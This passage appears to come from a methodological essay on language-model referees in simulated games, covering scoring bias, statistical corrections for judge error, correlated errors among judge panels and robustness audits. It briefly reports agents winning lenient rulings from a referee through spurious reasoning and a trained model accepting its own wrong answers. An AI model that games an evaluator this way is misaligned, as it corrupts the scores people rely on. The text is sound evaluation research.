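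A referee from another company may avoid this preference but still miss the same errors as the players. After the training in Zhou's experiment, the model accepted 91% of its own wrong answers, up from 65%. A Gemma model that had played no part in the training accepted 92% of them, up from 76%, and a Llama model accepted 57%, up from 48%.

### Leniency that follows the story

A referee may score more generously in a light-hearted story than in a grim one. If the scenario sets the tone and the generosity adds the same amount to every variant's score, it cancels out as long as all the profiles run in the same scenarios. If the referee instead uses a wider range of scores in some stories, those stories count for more in the average. This doesn't change the best response within each scenario, but it can change the best response across all of them.

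Chen and colleagues compared story settings, which is the closest they came to measuring the effect of tone. The models wrongly waived 8.4% of rolls in modern cities and 10.4% in ancient China, with 1920s cities and wilderness in between. At even odds, the 2-point difference is worth only about 0.01 per check, and it would apply to all the players in the same story.

Tone does more harm when the agents create it. If Persuader alone makes a story more dramatic and the referee rewards Persuader for the drama, the reward is another form of b. But if the drama requires two Persuaders, the reward can create a new equilibrium. Suppose the referee adds 0.15 to both payoffs when both firms use Persuader, so that u(Q,Q) appears to be 0.55. Both firms using Plain is still an equilibrium, but so is both using Persuader, because switching to Plain would appear to lower a firm's payoff from 0.55 to 0.50.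 In a large population, Persuader would take over if it started with a share above one half. An analyst who found only the Plain equilibrium would be right about the intended game but could still be wrong about what the refereed population does.

### Robust and fragile conclusions

Let D be the largest plausible difference between the bonuses of two variants facing the same opponents. If one variant outscores another by G in the refereed game, its lead in the intended game is at least G − D. If D is 0.07, a lead of 0.20 shrinks to no less than 0.13, but a lead of 0.02 could easily have the wrong sign. If the lead exceeds D against every opponent, the first variant also dominates the second in the intended game.

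The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. If an analyst knows the referee favours Persuader, but Plain still scores higher, Plain's true lead is at least as large as its lead in the refereed scores. Even a small lead is then good evidence that Plain is better, provided it is clearly larger than the sampling error.

Wide gaps also tend to persist when a referee becomes more or less lenient towards both sides. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits among four litigation strategies with a permissive judge and a strict one, both coded as probabilities. Overall win rates, counting a settlement as half a win, were 74%, 57%, 43% and 25%, and the order was the same under both judges. But a rating based on matches between all pairs of strategies put the strategy with the highest win rate third. Neither judge was biased towards a particular style of argument, so the experiment doesn't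 test the effect of b.

Similarly, a profile's true regret is at most its refereed regret plus D. For an equilibrium of the estimated table, sampling error adds at most another 2e. With D = 0.07, a player could gain as much as 0.07 by deviating from a profile with zero refereed regret, even after unlimited runs.

The exact shares in a mixture are much more sensitive to the referee's bias. In the negotiation game, each extra 0.01 of bonus moves 20% of the population from Plain to Persuader, because Plain's advantage changes by only 0.05 between a market full of Plain and a market full of Persuader. Shares are steadier when payoffs depend more strongly on the opponents. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat needs a 6% share to spread, and a bonus of one whole point for always defecting would raise that to 12%. A slight preference for one agent's style can also reverse close rankings.

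Even with an accurate referee, the claim that no profitable deviation exists is fragile, because the search may have missed one. A biased referee can make a profitable deviation look unprofitable. At b = 0.12, a firm in an all-Persuader market appears to lose 0.02 by switching to Plain when it would gain 0.10. The referee may also underrate a variant so badly that the search discards it, and later correcting the scores of the variants in the table won't recover it.

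## Reducing referee error and checking conclusions against it

An analyst who suspects a biased referee can redesign the simulation to leave less room for bias, estimate the bias and subtract it, or calculate how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Design changes

The surest way to remove scoring bias is to have code compute the payoffs from discrete choices, as when Omar picks a price from a list. Persuasive writing then raises a player's payoff only if it changes what the other player does. However, the payoffs include only what the designer thought to list, and the game master can still misinform the players before they choose.

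When actions have to stay in free text, code can at least track what each player owns. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, recommend a ledger that checks whether a player owns something before recording its transfer. This check wouldn't catch a sale recorded at the wrong price, but it addresses a problem they mention from preliminary tests of a simulated society, Emergence World, in which agents kept up plausible conversation while making false claims about their resources.

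Another option is to give the referee the complete current state and the rules at every step, so it doesn't have to reconstruct them from the conversation. Liu and colleagues used such a prompt in *EnvSimBench* and also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 6,230 examples of correct updates. It got the resulting data entirely right in 45.3% of the 400 samples, compared with 42.3% for the best of seven larger models, a difference of 12 samples. All the models received the full state and rules, so this comparison doesn't show whether the prompt helps. The fine-tuned model's lead reached 10 percentage points on updates with one to four changes, but largely disappeared on larger updates.

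The small, specialised model takes much less compute to run, but its training examples came from executing code. Where such code exists, a simulation can usually run it instead of using a model. The model would be more valuable in worlds without coded rules, but Liu and colleagues say that using it there would require separate validation.

A simulation could also have one model restate each action in neutral words before another model rules on it. In the *Call of Cthulhu* study, players avoided many more dice rolls when they gave spurious reasoning than when they described the same actions plainly, and a perfect restatement would remove that difference. But the model that writes the restatement reads the spurious reasoning first and may repeat it as fact. Restatement also works better for a jump between rooftops than for a strike meeting, where a neutral summary would remove the speech whose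 effect the referee has to judge.

Separating the narrator from the scorer prevents a model from grading a story it has just written. Berlaimont and colleagues similarly separated the model that checks actions from the one that narrates them. Six of their nine players found the checks useful for immersion, which is weak evidence about accuracy. If the scorer reads the narrator's prose, any mistakes in the prose carry over into the scoring. Giving the scorer only the record of transfers, votes and other state changes prevents the narrator's style from influencing the score, but errors in the record can still affect it.

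### Correcting a payoff from a sample

If people or code can score some of the runs correctly, the analyst can estimate the referee's bias and subtract it. Suppose a negotiation scores 1 if the firm's agent met its aims and 0 if it didn't. The referee scores 2,200 runs of Persuader against Plain, and people also score 200 of them, chosen at random. People count 110 successes and 90 failures. The referee marks 99 of those successes and 25 of those failures as successes, for a total of 124. The success rate based on the referee's scores is 62% in the sample and also 62% in the other 2,000 runs.

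A general formula for the corrected payoff is

û = h̄ + λ(r̄ − r̄ₛ)

where h̄ is the average human score in the sample, r̄ₛ is the referee's average on the same runs, and r̄ is its average on the remaining runs. With λ = 1, this is the estimator used in prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few trusted labels with many model predictions. With λ = 0, it ignores the referee. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends a version called PPI++, which chooses λ to minimise the variance.

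Here the estimate is 0.55 + λ(0.62 − 0.62) = 0.55 for any λ. To find the interval for λ = 1, subtract the referee's score from the human score in each sampled run. The result is −1 in 25 runs, 1 in 11 and 0 in the rest, so its variance is about 0.175. The referee's scores have a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. The standard error is therefore

√(0.175/200 + 0.236/2,000) ≈ 0.032

and the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.61. Other ways of using the same data give different margins:

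| Estimate | Payoff | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Referee alone | 0.62 | ±0.021 |
| People alone (λ = 0) | 0.55 | ±0.069 |
| Both, λ = 1 | 0.55 | ±0.062 |
| Both, λ = 0.6 | 0.55 | ±0.055 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.55 | ±0.090 |

The referee's scores alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. They put Persuader's payoff above the 0.60 that Plain earns against Plain, while the corrected estimates put it below. At λ = 0.6, which is about the best choice here, the interval still just includes 0.60. If Plain's payoff had a similar margin of error, it would take about 500 human-scored runs per entry and 5,000 refereed ones for the gap of 0.05 to equal two standard errors.

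The last row uses a formula from medical screening that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted to model judges. It uses the referee's accuracy on true successes, q₁ = 99/110, and on true failures, q₀ = 65/90:

û = (r̄ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = 0.342/0.622 = 0.55

The formula's interval is wider than the one from human scores alone. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough for the formula to give lower variance than human scoring, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The formula's advantage is that it stays valid when the labelled runs have a different success rate from the new ones, as long as the referee's error rates are the same. An analyst who draws the labelled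 runs at random from the current ones doesn't need that protection.

Each entry needs its own sample. If the referee scores Plain without bias, its payoff against Plain should stay at 0.60. Applying Persuader's correction of −0.07 would lower it to 0.53, below Persuader's 0.55, and reverse the correct order. Fiedler reports such a reversal for two models answering biology questions. The first model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate with shared error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind). PPI++ with separate samples correctly put the first model ahead but exaggerated its lead to about 14 points, because the judge was barely better than chance at grading one of the models.

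Having humans score the whole table would be expensive, but with five variants, testing whether everyone using A is an equilibrium takes only five payoffs, or 1,000 human scores at 200 per payoff. The bootstrap can give a confidence interval for regret by resampling the human-scored runs along with the others and recalculating the corrections each time. A variant found later by prompt search needs a new sample of human scores, because the search tends to select variants that the referee overrates.

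The amount of labelling a referee can save is also limited. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the required number of trusted labels by more than half. In the example above, the referee makes 200 human scores as informative as about 317.

This correction leaves two errors. People who score finished transcripts may accept the game master's account of events, and so fail to correct a deal that should not have gone through. They may also favor eloquent agents themselves. Where available, code or people who see only the record of what changed hands would be a better standard.

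### Solving the game under several referees

An analyst without trusted scores can still check whether the conclusion depends on the referee by repeating the scoring with different models and prompts, solving each table separately, and reporting the range of equilibria. Calculating each profile's regret in every table also helps. In the negotiation game, referees that add 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12 to Persuader's payoff give equilibria with 100%, 60% and 0% Plain. The profile in which everyone uses Plain has a regret of 0, 0.02 and 0.07 in the three tables, and the profile in which everyone uses Persuader has a regret of 0.06, 0.03 and 0. The choice of equilibrium therefore depends on the referee, but no one in either profile appears to lose more than 0.07 by not switching strategies.

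Each new scorer costs one more pass over the stored transcripts, while each new game master requires new runs.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, show why testing one alternative model or prompt isn't enough. They ran a standard ten-round prisoner's dilemma and described the same payoff-maximising character in prose, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, pairs with the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs with prose. The format made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With DeepSeek-V3.2 the difference was 1 point, so a researcher who tested only that model would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

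Ye and colleagues varied the agents but not the referee. A referee also reads a prompt, so the format of its instructions should be tested in the same way. They recommend choosing the variations in advance, stating what results would mean the conclusion still holds, and testing more thoroughly when the claim is stronger. They answer the objection that full audits cost too much by saying that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect the claim and report what they left untested.

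### Why a panel can share a bias

Averaging several referees doesn't remove a bias they have in common. Let referee k's score for variant v be

score = intended payoff + B(v) + bₖ(v) + noise

where B(v) is the bias that all the referees share and bₖ(v) is particular to one of them. If the particular biases are independent and centred on zero, they shrink in the average as the panel grows, and so does independent noise. B(v) stays the same. If every referee overrates Persuader by 0.07, a panel of a hundred overrates it by 0.07 too.

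Studies of model judges have found that they share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the average correlation ρ between judges' errors when choosing the better of two answers. They converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The errors of ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21, so together they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. Choosing frontier judges from different providers didn't help much, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for judges from the same provider.

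Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority was right slightly less often than that of the three frontier judges alone (91.5% versus 93.3%). Adding judges whose errors are more independent doesn't help if they make many more errors.

Kohli tested nine judges on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

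These tasks are very different from strategic simulations, so the exact correlations may not carry over. But such correlations make disagreement between referees more informative than agreement. If two referees put different variants first, at least one has the order wrong, but if ten agree, they may share a preference for the winner's style.

### The smallest bias that would overturn a conclusion

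An analyst can also work backwards and ask how wrong the referee would have to be. To test whether everyone using strategy s is an equilibrium, calculate its lead over the best alternative:

G = r(s,s) − max over s′ ≠ s of r(s′,s)

Here r is the refereed payoff, with the player's own strategy first and everyone else's second. The conclusion is wrong only if the referee overrated s relative to some alternative by more than the gap between their refereed payoffs, and G is the smallest such gap. If the table comes from a limited number of runs, the lower confidence limit on G is a safer figure.

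Suppose a model had scored the ten-round prisoner's dilemma and produced the same table as the code. Against tit for tat, tit for tat earns 30 and always defect earns 14, so switching to always defect could be profitable only if the referee had underrated it by more than 16 points. But always cooperate also earns 30, so G is zero and even the slightest underrating of always cooperate would overturn the equilibrium, though the regret would be just as small. It is therefore often more useful to claim that regret is below a chosen limit than that it is exactly zero. The claim holds as long as the bias is less than the limit minus the refereed regret.

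To test a conclusion about population change, the analyst can add a bonus to one variant's payoff in every cell, solve the model again, and search for the smallest bonus that changes the outcome. When the three variants start with equal shares, tit for tat drives out the defectors, but a bonus of 3.5 points per game for always defect would let the defectors take over instead. Once everyone plays tit for tat, defection would need a bonus of 16 points to become profitable. The table therefore supports the conclusion that defection doesn't pay in a tit for tat population more firmly than the conclusion that defectors die out from equal starting shares.

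An analysis has to compare its result with a plausible size for the referee's bias. In the human-scored sample, the referee overrated Persuader by 0.07 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13). If the referee scores Plain without bias, this error could explain a refereed lead for Persuader of up to about 0.13.

### Running a known game through the game master

The most direct way to test a language-model referee is on a game with known payoffs. The analyst writes scripted agents for a simple game, such as the fruit sale, and computes every payoff in code. The same agents then play in free text while the game master narrates, updates the accounts and scores the result. The analyst compares the two payoff tables cell by cell to find the bias in each entry, then solves both to see whether the bias changes the equilibrium.

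Some scripts should make identical offers in different words. Their intended payoffs are then equal, so any difference in their measured payoffs beyond sampling error is a referee bias towards a style of writing. At the noise level assumed for the negotiation game, detecting a bias of 0.05 takes about 250 runs per script.

No comparison of this kind seems to have been published. The closest is Dizaji's pair of simulations, in which similar societies built and traded houses in Concordia and in the AI-Economist, a simulator with coded rules. In the AI-Economist, a system that counted the agents' votes and acted on them had the highest ratio of building to trading, whereas the Concordia result depended on the game master's aim. The difference can't be attributed to the game master, because the AI-Economist's agents had learned by trial and error while Concordia's used a language model. Dizaji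 also compared patterns of behaviour rather than payoff tables.

*EnvSimBench* checks single updates against known answers, and *SocialGym* checks a judge's scores against the results under the rules. A full test would combine both checks over a whole game. It still would not show how well the game master handles a strike speech, because no code can supply the correct result.

### What a simulation can show about the world

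Even a referee that matches the intended game perfectly doesn't show that the intended game resembles reality. Taillandier and colleagues warn of a "fluency fallacy", in which evaluators fail to distinguish sound decisions from unsound ones because the agents explain both so well. They propose measuring it as

FF = 1 − AUC

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sound decision gets a higher plausibility rating than a randomly chosen unsound one. A value of 0.5 means that the ratings are no better than chance, and a higher value means that they mislead. They haven't yet measured it, so how common the problem is remains unknown.

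One of their suggested tests is easy to apply to a strike meeting. A weighted coin flip replaces each worker's decision, with the chance of striking set to how often the language-model worker struck on average, and everything else stays the same. If just as many strikes succeed, the conversations probably contributed nothing beyond those averages. Another test reverses an incentive, such as the bonus for striking, and checks whether the agents' choices move in the expected direction.

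Taillandier and colleagues also warn of "physics washing", where a rigorous simulated environment makes poorly tested behaviour look credible. An exact equilibrium calculation can have the same effect on an unreliable payoff table.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, offer a scale for stating what a simulation can explain. The strike examples here are invented:

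| Level | What the researcher adds | In the strike simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Workers talk and vote |
| 1 | A precisely defined target | How often at least three workers strike |
| 2 | A hypothesis about the real cause | Speeches work by convincing workers that others will join |
| 3 | Evidence bearing on that hypothesis | Hiding the others' intentions stops strikes, as in records of real disputes |

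Zhao and colleagues place many studies of language models playing games at level 1. These studies can show what the models do, but not why people behave as they do. Level-1 simulations are also a poor guide to untried policies, because nobody has established which of their parts correspond to real causes. Higher levels aren't automatically better, since a researcher who only wants to compare models doesn't need a theory of strikes.

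Regret depends on what would happen if a player switched strategies. In an empirical game, unlike in most of the simulations they discuss, an analyst can run that switch in the simulator. A level-1 study can therefore support a claim about regret in the refereed game. Extending that claim to real strikers or firms requires a hypothesis and evidence.

There is a good case for taking that step in some situations. Much of the criticism concerns language models that stand in for people. But a firm choosing between two negotiating agents can simulate the same programs it would deploy, so there is no doubt about whether they represent the right players. The simulation could still be wrong about the other side, or the referee could make errors. The firm can check for these problems by comparing the simulated ranking with results from a few real negotiations.

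Simulations in ordinary language can also include promises, threats and arguments that a short list of actions would leave out. Taillandier and colleagues accept such simulations for training games, and for exploring hypotheses if the patterns persist when the random seed, wording and model change. They reject precise forecasts from unconstrained models, but leave open whether the problem lies with language models in general or only with current ones. Ye and colleagues add that every empirical method is sensitive to some of the researcher's choices, and that results that hold up in audits across several models deserve more weight than those that don't, even if they are still weaker evidence than experiments with people.
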